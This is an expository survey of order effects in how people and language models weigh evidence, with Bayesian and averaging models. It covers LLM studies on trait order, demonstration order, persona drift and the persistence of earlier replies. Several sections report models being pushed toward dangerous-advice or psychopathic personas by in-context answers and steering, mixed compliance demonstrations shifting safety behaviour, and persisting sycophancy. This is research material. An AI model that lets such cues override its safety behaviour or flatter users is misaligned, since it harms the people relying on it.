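$$R = \frac{w_0 s_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i}{w_0 + \sum_i w_i}$$

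where $s_i$ is how favourable trait $i$ is by itself, $w_i$ is its weight, and $s_0$ is the neutral impression the listener starts with. Primacy follows if the weights fall from the first trait to the last. When experimenters made people attend to every word, for example by asking them to recall the list afterwards or to say each word aloud, primacy shrank or turned into recency. This favours Anderson's explanation, since a change of meaning shouldn't depend on whether people expect a memory test.

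### Averaging and adding

Anderson's rule averages the evidence, whereas Bayes' rule in the Warm and Hostile example adds it up. If a listener starts at 5 on a ten-point scale and gives every trait the same weight as that starting point, two traits worth 9 each produce an impression of 7.7. Two more traits worth 6 each, though favourable, pull the average down to 7.0. Under Bayes' rule, two lines that each triple the odds of Warm give a probability of 0.90, and two more that each multiply the odds by 1.2 raise it to 0.93. Anderson found that people's impressions follow the average, with mildly favourable traits making a very favourable description less attractive.

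This doesn't make people irrational, because the two rules suit different questions. Adding log-odds is correct for deciding which of two characters a speaker has, while averaging is correct for estimating a quantity, such as how often the speaker is courteous. Laplace's rule for estimating a coin's chance of heads, for example, averages the observed flips with a starting guess of 0.5 that counts as much as two flips. Even an exact Bayesian model should therefore behave differently when asked to rate someone's warmth from 1 to 10 than when asked whether the person is warm or hostile.

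Summing and averaging both ignore order when the weights are equal, but they give different results when attention declines over the description. In a sum, the later lines then contribute less, even if every line points the same way. Declining attention doesn't change an average without a starting impression if the traits are equally favourable, because any weights give the same result. So an order experiment that uses ratings needs descriptions with conflicting traits.

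### Judging at the end or along the way

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) added another variable, the timing of the judgement. For short series of simple, conflicting evidence, they predicted recency if people judge after every item and primacy if they judge only at the end.

Their explanation for the recency is that bad news hurts a good impression more than a bad one. Let $S$ be the current belief, between 0 and 1, and $s$ the strength of the next item, between −1 and 1. In a simple version of their model,

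$$S_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} S + (1-S)\,s & \text{if } s > 0 \\ S + S\,s & \text{if } s < 0 \end{cases}$$

If a belief starts at 0.5 and is updated after each item, a favourable item of strength 0.4 raises it to 0.70, and an equally strong unfavourable one then lowers it to 0.42. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58, so the later item has more influence. On Hogarth and Einhorn's account, people who judge only at the end form an impression from the first items and then adjust it once for all the rest, which favours the first items. When the items are complex, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to update after each one even if they were asked to judge only at the end, so recency would appear either way.

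A language model that reads a whole description in one prompt is like someone who judges at the end, while a chatbot that replies after every message is closer to someone who judges along the way. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared these formats on sequences of up to 100 coin flips. Smaller models sometimes gave visibly different estimates when the flips arrived one per turn than when they all arrived in a single prompt, and the difference shrank in larger models. The researchers didn't reverse the flips, so the comparison shows only that the format can matter, not that replying along the way produces a recency effect.

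### Asch's experiment on chatbots

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Each of the 200 test cases presented two job candidates with the same six traits, three positive and three negative, chosen at random. The candidates differed only in whether the positive or the negative traits came first. The traits came from the 18 pairs of opposites, such as generous and ungenerous, that Asch's participants had used to describe their impressions.

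In the first experiment, each prompt included both candidates, and the model had to choose one to interview. In the second, each prompt included only one candidate, whom the model rated from 1 to 5. Hämäläinen then compared the two ratings.

| Presentation | Model | Preferred positive traits first | Preferred negative traits first | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | ChatGPT | 65.5% | 31% | 2% |
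| Together | Gemini | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Together | Claude | – | – | – |
| Separately | ChatGPT | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Separately | Gemini | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Separately | Claude | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Claude refused every paired choice, usually because the candidates had the same characteristics in a different order. Refusing was arguably the right answer, but ChatGPT refused only 1.5% of the choices.

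When rating candidates separately, all three models favoured the one whose good traits came last. This is a recency effect, the opposite of what Asch found in people. Among the pairs with unequal ratings, ChatGPT favoured the negative-first version in 46 of 65, Claude in 35 of 45 and Gemini in 118 of 121. There was no control for random variation between runs, but such variation would favour each order about equally often, so it is unlikely to explain the direction of the effect. The size is less certain, because a model could lean slightly towards recency in every case and still give both candidates the same whole-number rating.

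ChatGPT's preference reversed when it saw the candidates together. Hämäläinen describes this paired version as closer to Asch's experiment, but the group sizes in *HumanStudy-Bench* show that Asch gave the two orders to separate groups, so the separate ratings are the better replication. They are also better evidence about weighting, because a model that sees both lists can detect that they contain the same words and then has to choose on some other basis. It might, for instance, treat the first traits as the ones the writer considered most important.

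Hämäläinen suggests that the recency effect comes from training on next-word prediction, which rewards attention to nearby text. This explanation fits the experiments in which small models learned recency from tasks that required only the latest words, but nobody has tested it on these ratings. The prompts also didn't state that the order was random, and a model could have learned that people who end a description with the person's strengths tend to mean it favourably.

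### Weighing evidence or repeating a finding

Asch's study is in many textbooks, so a model that reproduces its result may only have learned what participants are supposed to do. An intermediate possibility is that the model correctly predicts how people would respond without having the same bias in its own judgements.

Liu and colleagues reconstructed four of Asch's experiments along with 11 other studies. Two of the four experiments reversed the order of traits. The other two changed a single word, replacing "warm" with "cold" or "polite" with "blunt". The researchers ran ten models, each with as many simulated participants as the original study had human ones, and scored agreement with the human results from 0 to 1. For a well-established human effect, the score is roughly the probability that the models' answers show the same effect, and an effect in the opposite direction scores close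 to zero. The average score was 0.46 for the four social psychology studies, compared with 0.38 for studies of cognitive biases and 0.34 for studies of strategic games.

That average doesn't show whether models have Asch's primacy effect, because Asch's is only one of the four studies it includes, and a model could do well on that study by responding to "warm" and "cold" without reproducing the order effect. Most versions of the prompt also described the model as a human participant in a psychology experiment, which may have led it to predict a participant's answer instead of giving its own.

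Liu and colleagues argue that memory doesn't explain their results, because models recognise many of these experiments and still fail to reproduce them. They tested this on two other studies. In one, people call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source in every run and GPT-OSS-120B in only 5%, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. In the other, a game about trust, DeepSeek identified the source in 95% of runs and GPT-OSS in 65%, but both scored below 0.36. Rewriting the materials lowered the average score by at most 0.05.

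So naming a study is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result. But a model may have absorbed a result without being able to name its source, and it is unclear how well these controls apply to Asch's study. The recency in Hämäläinen's separate ratings is stronger evidence against recall, since a model repeating Asch's finding would have shown primacy. Recall is a more plausible explanation for ChatGPT's primacy, which appeared only when two reversed lists were shown side by side, making the purpose of the experiment easy to guess.

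Anderson's formula suggests a better test. For two traits with position weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, swapping them changes the impression by

$$\frac{(w_1 - w_2)(s_1 - s_2)}{w_0 + w_1 + w_2}$$

The change from swapping two traits is proportional to the difference between their values. Swapping "brilliant" and "cruel" should therefore matter much more than swapping "tidy" and "quiet". An experimenter could measure each trait's value from descriptions that contain only that trait, then check whether order effects follow this proportion across hundreds of new lists. A model that merely repeats a known finding would not be expected to pass this test. If a model shows primacy only on Asch's original list, it has probably memorised the list.

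### Reordering an interview

A list of traits states the evaluation directly, whereas in conversation a reader has to infer what someone is like from what they say. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. In one task, a model reads a person's answers and predicts how a hypothetical change, such as keeping camera footage for only two days, would affect that person's opinion.

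The models did use the interviews. GPT-4o was right 63% of the time with the person's own answers, 40% with only demographic information and 39% with someone else's answers on the same topic. Most of the benefit disappeared when the person's interview was on a different topic, with accuracy falling to 45%.

Li and colleagues tested three changes to 23 participants' interviews about surveillance to see which answers affected a Qwen model's accuracy. Deleting the first seven question-and-answer pairs reduced accuracy sharply. Keeping those seven and replacing the rest with small talk about the weather did not reduce accuracy, and sometimes improved it slightly. Moving the first seven to the end reduced accuracy substantially when the context window was short.

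The last result is more likely due to truncation than to primacy. Suppose an interview has 17 pairs and the model can read only the first ten. In the original order, those ten include all seven informative pairs. When the seven are moved to the end, the first ten are the original pairs 8 to 17, so the model sees none of the informative ones. The experiment then compares having the evidence with not having it, and doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to evidence in different positions. If the model favoured recent text and could read everything, moving the best answers to the end should have helped.

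Li and colleagues suggest that long interviews may cause a recency bias towards less relevant answers. As the number of answers supplied increased, their predictions of opinion change varied by at most one percentage point, while predictions of existing opinions tended to improve. This is compatible with a recency bias, but it would also happen if the later answers contained little new information. A fair comparison would include every pair in both orders. Even that would be imperfect, because the interviewer, also a language model, based its follow-up questions on earlier answers, and moving those answers to the end would put the follow-ups before the answers that prompted them.

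### When a speaker's style changes what the words mean

Asch's idea that one trait alters the meaning of another has a precise counterpart in Bayesian inference. Suppose a patient's condition is equally likely to be serious or mild, and the patient is equally likely to be a plain reporter or a minimiser, who plays symptoms down. The patient mentions "a bit of discomfort", with these probabilities:

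| | Plain reporter | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Serious condition | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mild condition | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The patient also says "I never like to bother doctors". A minimiser says this with probability 0.9 and a plain reporter with probability 0.1, whatever the condition. An exact Bayesian who considers condition and style together gives a serious condition a probability of 0.48 after both remarks, in either order.

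A reader who judges severity from each remark as it arrives, and never revises that judgement, can reach different answers depending on the order. If the remark about doctors comes first, this reader already suspects that the speaker plays down symptoms, so they discount the mild wording and also reach a probability of 0.48. If it comes second, the reader has already lowered the probability to 0.36 and leaves it there because the remark about doctors contains nothing about symptoms. The order effect comes from a failure to reinterpret earlier evidence, so a formula that assigns one fixed weight to each position would misdescribe it.

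Samanta and colleagues studied this kind of inference in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They divided each of 100 medical cases into five to eight pieces, and another language model, playing the patient, revealed one piece per turn. The patient reported accurately, exaggerated, minimised or insisted on a self-diagnosis. After each turn, the researchers asked the model being tested for the probabilities of the four styles and of four levels of urgency, rotating the answer options to cancel any preference for a particular letter.

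The larger models recognised the style well. By the middle of the conversation, the best model gave the correct style a probability of about 0.80, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Yet the error in their urgency ratings stayed roughly the same as they received more evidence. When the researchers added the model's own best guess about the style to the urgency question, several medium-sized and large models became more accurate. These models could evidently infer the style without fully using it to interpret the symptoms. This weakness would produce the order effect in the example, but *BayesBench* kept each case's evidence in its original order, so whether the effect occurs is unknown.

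In a second task from the same benchmark, models read 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models either received the facts in instalments or heard them from a simulated poster to whom they replied. In conversation, they were more lenient towards the poster, especially early on, and smaller models tended to remain so. Order alone can't explain this difference, because the facts came in the same order in both conditions. The models' own sympathetic replies may have contributed, since these became part of the context. Without the comparison, the lingering leniency could be mistaken for a primacy effect, because when the poster was at fault, the incriminating facts mostly came late.

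### Learning what a user wants

Preferences are easier to study than personality because a researcher can specify a simulated user's preferences exactly. In another *BayesBench* task, models had to identify which of four types a user belonged to from 50 film ratings and then predict one more rating. A better estimate of the user's type didn't guarantee a better prediction. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the Bayesian answer, Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 45 for the user's type and Llama with 3 billion scored 61, but for the predicted rating the larger model scored 53 and the smaller one 28.

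Most of the work on order in this area uses a flight recommendation task. The simulated user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, found that Gemma 2 models did much worse than an exact Bayesian model and didn't improve as they saw more of the user's choices. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that follows such a rule gives the same answer whatever the order of the evidence, so order invariance is desirable only in a model that uses the evidence.

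Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models to imitate an exact Bayesian assistant, including the mistakes it made when it had little evidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* compares one of these models, based on Gemma 2 9B, with a version fine-tuned on the users' true choices. In the fifth round, the model trained to imitate the assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, and the model trained on true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

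The researchers then shuffled the first four rounds. This didn't significantly change either fine-tuned model's agreement with the exact assistant or the accuracy of the beliefs about the user extracted from its activations. The researchers concluded that both models are invariant to the order of the evidence. If so, Bayesian training isn't necessary for invariance, because training on true choices was enough.

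However, this test can miss order effects. Nothing in the task makes early rounds more informative than late ones, so shuffling replaces one arbitrary order with another. A model that relied heavily on the latest round would be about equally accurate on the original and shuffled conversations. Average agreement can also stay the same while individual answers change. With 84% agreement in each order, as many as 32% of conversations could switch between agreeing and disagreeing with the exact assistant. A direct test would present the same conversation in several orders and count how often the recommendation changes.

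Other results from the same study make a large order effect less likely in the model trained on Bayesian recommendations. The model matched an exact Bayesian 84% of the time, which it probably could not have done if it neglected most of the rounds. Agreement fell to 56% when the researchers restricted the model's attention so that it had to pass a running belief from round to round, and to 68% when it could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once. Both restrictions impaired the model, but the difference suggests that it relies more on combining the evidence at the end than on updating step by step, and so has less opportunity to overwrite early evidence.

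It is doubtful how far this extends to judging a person's character. The users in the shuffled conversations always chose the flight that best fitted their preferences, so their choices never contradicted one another. Order effects are easiest to see when the evidence conflicts. The prompt also said that the preferences would stay the same, which removed one good reason to favour recent choices. The evidence consisted of four numbers per flight, in a fixed format, over five rounds. Models based on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave similar results, but all three models had under 10 billion parameters and had been trained on this one task. The study supports the claim that a model can learn to combine several choices by a consistent user, but it did not test how a model judges someone whose behaviour changes, such as a courteous speaker who suddenly turns curt.

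### The order of sentences in a profile

Many dialogue systems start with a profile made of short sentences, such as "I have two dogs" and "I work at night", followed by the conversation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Personalized Dialogue Generation via Order-Insensitive Representation Regularization*, found that the order of these sentences greatly affected the quality and consistency of replies from GPT-2 and BART, two early transformer models. The order should not matter, because the sentences are separate facts. To reduce the effect, they trained a model to represent the same profile similarly in different orders.

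Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, instead use a method for newer models that deliberately orders the sentences of a profile, taking into account how positive or negative they are. Both studies evaluate the replies, not the model's estimate of the person, so a bad order might worsen the reply without changing that estimate. A profile can also describe a character the model has to play, in which case the model's own replies soon add evidence about who is speaking.

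## Order effects in the character the model itself plays

A chatbot's own replies are evidence about the character it is playing, because in the text language models learn from, a speaker who has been curt for three turns is usually curt in the fourth. Example replies that a developer writes for the assistant can serve as the same kind of evidence, because they have the same format as replies the model generated.

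A model's own output can provide information about the character it is playing, because the conversation partly determines that character. By contrast, when a model simulates patients in a drug trial, the results contain no new information about the drug. If a model starts out equally likely to play Warm or Hostile, a courteous first reply raises the probability of Warm to 0.67, while a curt one lowers it to 0.25.

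### Personas carried by yes-or-no answers

Very slight evidence can change the character a model plays. Radmard prompted a model with either a persona that gave dangerous advice in a single area, such as medicine or sports, or one that gave safe advice. After the model had answered questions in that area, it had to answer "Yes" or "No" to nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" Radmard selected the nonsense questions whose answers best distinguished the two personas, and paired each with the answer that one persona was more likely to give than the other.

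Radmard then put these questions and answers into a new conversation and measured the probability the model assigned to prewritten pieces of safe and dangerous advice. Absurd questions might affect a model whatever the answers are, so the control used the same questions in the same order with random answers. Any difference from the control must come from the answers.

In Mistral Small 24B, answers taken from the dangerous persona made dangerous advice more probable than random answers did. Answers from one area also had this effect in others, so they carried more information about the persona's general character than about its topic. The results were less consistent in Llama 3.1 8B, where only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every area, and financial advice barely changed with any of the answers.

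Bayes' rule shows how such weak clues can add up. If the dangerous persona says "Yes" to a question 55% of the time and the safe one 45%, a "Yes" multiplies the odds of the dangerous persona by only 1.22. Twenty answers that each favor the dangerous persona this strongly multiply the odds by about 55. Radmard chose answers that all leaned the same way, which rarely happens in ordinary conversation, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models can make this kind of inference than that they often do. It also doesn't measure order effects, because the order was the same in every condition.

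One experiment suggests that a model does not always continue as it began. Radmard removed the persona prompt before collecting the yes-or-no answers but left the dangerous advice in the context. In Mistral, these answers had the opposite effect and made later advice safer than random answers did. Radmard suggests that the model adopts a defensive persona when the context contains dangerous advice but nothing that explains it. If so, the same earlier replies can be evidence for different characters, depending on what else is in the context.

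### The order of demonstrations

Researchers discovered that order matters by studying simpler tasks. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label another. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, reordering the four reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They attributed much of this to recency. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The same bias appeared in a task about facts, where the model repeated answers from the demonstrations too often. The excess was about 8 percentage points for each of the first two demonstrations, 14 for the third and 16 for the fourth.

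Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% in the next largest. The pattern of labels, such as two negatives followed by two positives, also had no consistent effect across models. A recency bias shared by all the models should have made the same patterns good or bad in each of them, so it can't be the whole explanation of order effects.

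Most of the bad orders made the model choose one label far too often. Zhao and colleagues had proposed correcting this by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A" and rescaling its probabilities so that the labels were equally likely for that input. Lu and colleagues found that this improved accuracy a lot but still left large differences between orders.

Newer models are much more stable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same demonstrations and 2.3 across different sets. In GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations (2.3 against 2.0), though some of that may be random variation between runs. In Gemma 3, order mattered less (1.6 against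 2.6). The best order for one dataset was no better than a random order on another.

More demonstrations don't always make order less important. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 14B with up to 128 demonstrations, shuffling them five times for each model. On classification tasks, accuracy varied little between orders, in line with earlier findings that order matters less as demonstrations accumulate. On reasoning tasks, where each demonstration included a worked solution, the variation grew with the number of demonstrations. The researchers propose that a model learns from worked solutions somewhat as a student learns from a course, so it helps if each one leads gradually to the next. Arranging them this way improved accuracy by up to 5.42 percentage points on a mathematics task with 64 demonstrations.

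It is unclear which of these cases a persona resembles. Yes-or-no answers in character are much like classification, and their order may matter less as their number grows. Long replies that show how a character thinks are more like worked solutions.

### How evidence for a persona adds up

These studies measured accuracy, which has no direct counterpart for a persona. The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas instead describes how the model's belief changes as demonstrations accumulate:

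$$\log \frac{p(\text{persona} \mid \text{context})}{p(\text{not persona} \mid \text{context})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds of the persona before any demonstrations, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $\gamma$ is the strength of their evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the returns diminish. The term $a\,m$ is the effect of steering, in which a researcher adds a vector associated with the persona to the model's activations; $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ is the effect per unit of strength.

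The data covered five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to say whether it would make them. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for one word couldn't be mistaken for a persona. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns between a user and the assistant. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, but the equation also fitted the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations, and models from two other families.

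The derivation starts from a simple Bayesian learner, for whom every answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by the same amount. If all $N$ answers fit the persona, its log-odds should then rise in proportion to $N$. Real models gain less than this. To account for the difference, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model's error on the $n$th example, above some minimum, shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. Averaged over $N$ examples, this is

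$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

They multiply the $N$ units of evidence by this average and absorb the constant into $\gamma$, which gives $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

The equation explains why a persona can seem to appear suddenly. Take $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $b = -4$, with no steering. The persona's probability is 2% at the start, 12% after 4 demonstrations, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. In general, the persona becomes more likely than not after

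$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

demonstrations. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds would reduce this from 16 to 9 in the example. In the experiments, the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The steering term works only within limits, however, because very strong steering pushed the answers back towards chance.

### Three weighting rules with the same total

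With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, $N$ matching demonstrations provide total evidence of $\sqrt{N}$, so four demonstrations count only twice as much as one.

The model may follow a primacy rule, in which later demonstrations count less. The $n$th demonstration would then contribute $\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{n-1}$, which gives the first four weights of 1.00, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. It may instead follow a recency rule, in which demonstrations fade as new ones arrive. The same weights would then apply in reverse, and the latest demonstration would always count in full. Or the model may weigh all demonstrations equally and divide the net count by $\sqrt{N}$, in which case their order has no effect.

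Let A be an answer that fits the persona and B one that counts equally against it. Leaving out the starting log-odds, the rules give:

| Sequence | Primacy | Recency | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | +2.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| A, A, B, B | +0.83 | −0.83 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B | +0.64 | −0.64 | 0 |
| A, B, B, A | +0.54 | +0.54 | 0 |

Bigelow and colleagues had only the kind of data in the first row, where the three rules agree for every $N$, so their equation can fit perfectly under any of them. Taken literally, the derivation implies compression, because the discount multiplies the evidence as a whole. But the discount is a sum of contributions that shrink from one example to the next, which sounds more like primacy.

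The choice of rule matters more in longer contexts. After 64 A's followed by 64 B's, the odds are about 108 to 1 in favour of the persona under primacy (log-odds of +4.7), 108 to 1 against it under recency (−4.7) and even under compression (0).

Averaging over random orders hides the differences between the rules, even when the demonstrations are mixed. With $N_A$ answers of one kind and $N_B$ of the other, the average log-odds are $(N_A - N_B)/\sqrt{N}$ under all three rules. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 randomly drawn sequences for each condition, and they remark that their equation fits averages better than raw responses. Some of the scatter in the raw responses could be an order effect. A better experiment would compare A, A, B, B with B, B, A, A. The difference in log-odds is +1.66 under primacy, −1.66 under recency and zero under compression.

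The uniform data do count against recency with a constant forgetting factor, like those Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips, because the total evidence would then level off instead of growing like $\sqrt{N}$. Even at 0.88, the highest factor they found in a base model, a demonstration from 100 places back would have about three millionths of the latest one's weight, compared with 5% under the recency rule in the table.

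There is little direct evidence on how models weigh mixed conduct in earlier turns, but it points towards recency. Dai and Patel (2026) tested four models in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, and in three of them the conduct shown last had the most influence. This may not be an error, since a model that hasn't been told the order is random could infer that the character has changed.

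### The influence of earlier replies by distance

Experimenters control demonstrations, but in most conversations the evidence about the assistant consists of replies the model generated itself. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether these replies repeat earlier behaviour, specifically refusals, false answers and sycophancy (going along with whatever the user says). For each of three open models and six datasets, they generated 100 conversations and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour being studied.

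The measure is the probability that a reply shows the behaviour if the previous one did, plus the probability that it doesn't if the previous one didn't. If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. The average was 1.31, and refusals were the most persistent. GPT-5 scored between 1.02 and 1.23 on the four datasets without refusals, and Claude Opus 4.5 between 0.99 and 1.40.

These figures probably overstate the influence of earlier replies. Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before, to make the conversations coherent. Two similar harmful requests in a row would get two refusals even from a model with no memory. To address this, they also compared replies to the same question after different previous replies, using Llama 3.1 8B. Adding up the two probabilities from that test gives much lower figures for refusals:

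| Behaviour | Dataset | Three models, similar questions in sequence | Llama 3.1 8B, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| False answers | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right | SycophancyEval | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | SycophancyEval | 1.14 | 1.13 |

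The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the second uses one model and only questions that came up after both kinds of reply. Still, every figure in the second column is above 1, so earlier replies have some influence even when the question is the same. Persistence also weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing. They conclude that earlier behaviour carries over mainly in coherent conversations, but shuffling also separates similar questions, which would lower the measure even if nothing carried over.

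To see how far back the influence reaches, Simhi and colleagues compared two histories of $k$ replies. In one, every reply showed the behaviour. In the other, all did except the oldest:

$$\Delta_k = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{all } k \text{ replies show it}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{all but the oldest show it})$$

The difference fell steeply between one and two turns back, but was still positive at two and three. If only the latest reply mattered, the difference would be zero beyond one turn back.

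$\Delta_k$ would often fall even in a model that ignored order, so the fall alone doesn't show a recency effect. Laplace's rule, which counts all observations equally, gives 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 for the first three values, because one exception matters less in a longer history. But the observed fall is steep enough to suggest that recency contributes too. A more general measure, which covers every combination of earlier replies, also suggests this, because the latest reply again had the most influence. The simplest test would compare "refused, then answered" with "answered, then refused", since both histories contain the same evidence. The results cover only three turns, so they don't show how much a reply from 50 turns ago still matters.

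### Answers that push the next one away

So far, the assumption has been that an earlier reply makes similar replies more likely. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this in 22 open models with up to 73 billion parameters. Each conversation asked two different yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the model's first answer to "Yes" or "No" and measured the effect on the second:

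$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first was Yes}) - \ell(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first was No})$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of "Yes". The two conversations differed in a single token, so the difference must come from the first answer. There were 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 subjects, and the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey.

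In many models, the first answer pushed the second in the opposite direction more often than not. Only 19% of pairs had a positive $\kappa$ in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and 36% in the 70B version. Answers with a negative $\kappa$ can still be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But that doesn't explain why the same questions gave such different results before and after instruction tuning. The share of positive pairs fell from 93% to 48% in Mistral 7B, from 74% to 52% in Qwen3 4B and from 63% to 44% in Qwen2.5 7B.

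The effect was often modest. In all but one model, changing the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. Armstrong also found that each first answer shifted the network's activations along a direction that was much the same for all topics. Holding the activations at their average along that direction, over a range of layers, removed at least 83% of the effect in every model. The models differed in how later parts of the network responded to the shift. In the smallest models, ten attention heads (the separate units that carry information between tokens) could reproduce the whole effect, while in the two largest the top ten accounted for only 28–40% of it.

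Armstrong inserted these short survey answers, and a model might respond differently to longer replies of its own. The experiment also did not vary the distance between the two answers. But it does show that the influence of an earlier answer can depend on the role the model has been given. In a later release of Qwen3 4B, 12% of pairs had a positive $\kappa$ when the system prompt described a survey respondent, and 81% did when it described a helpful assistant.

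## Persona drift explained as loss of attention to the prompt

A system prompt stays at the top of the context while the conversation grows below it. One common explanation of persona drift is that the model attends less and less to the prompt, and so gradually stops following it.

### What researchers count as drift

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measures persona drift from the personality that a model's provider specified. Researchers use the term for several different changes. A chatbot told to reply in French may depart from that instruction and go back to English. A model playing a distractible student may lose that trait and begin to sound attentive. An agent called Paul may return to the default assistant and start introducing itself as Claude.

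Drift can also go in the opposite direction, away from the default assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports this in conversations about therapy and philosophy with models that had no system prompt. Because those models had no prompt to attend to, loss of attention can't explain every case of drift.

The measures differ too. A program can check whether a reply is in French, and a judge can rate how distractible a student sounds. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask a character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at turn $t$. They convert the answers $A^{(0)}$ and $A^{(t)}$ into vectors with an embedding model $E$, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and compute

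$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

This measure is zero if the vectors point the same way, and it counts any change of meaning as drift. An anxious character who feels calmer after a helpful conversation would therefore be scored as drifting, even though a real person might well feel calmer too.

### Two chatbots talking for eight rounds

The attention explanation comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts that specified a language, a character, an answer format, facts to remember or a way of answering multiple-choice questions. They paired each prompt with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1.

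In each conversation, two copies of the same chatbot talked for eight rounds under different system prompts, one playing the user and the other the agent being tested. The agent's prompt might be "Always reply in French", and the user's might be an instruction to reply joyfully. To measure drift at a given round, Li and colleagues returned to it, replaced the user's message with the probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and scored the agent's new answer. The probe never became part of the original conversation, so it couldn't remind the agent of its instruction in later rounds.

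In 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently, but its score still fell by about 10%. Both models are now several generations old.

The LLaMA agent also began to follow the user's instruction, though it had seen only the replies that the instruction produced. Li and colleagues did a run in which the user had no system prompt, and concluded from it that the user's instruction did not cause the drift. But a user without a prompt still has a default manner, which the agent could have picked up instead.

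### Attention share

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured the fraction of attention that falls on the system prompt. When a transformer produces token $t$, each attention head gives every token $i$ in the context a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, and these weights sum to 1. If the system prompt has $|s|$ tokens, its attention share is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

$\pi(t)$ stayed almost constant within a single reply by the agent but dropped sharply between replies, after the user had spoken. If attention were spread evenly over the context, $\pi(t)$ would instead shrink with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

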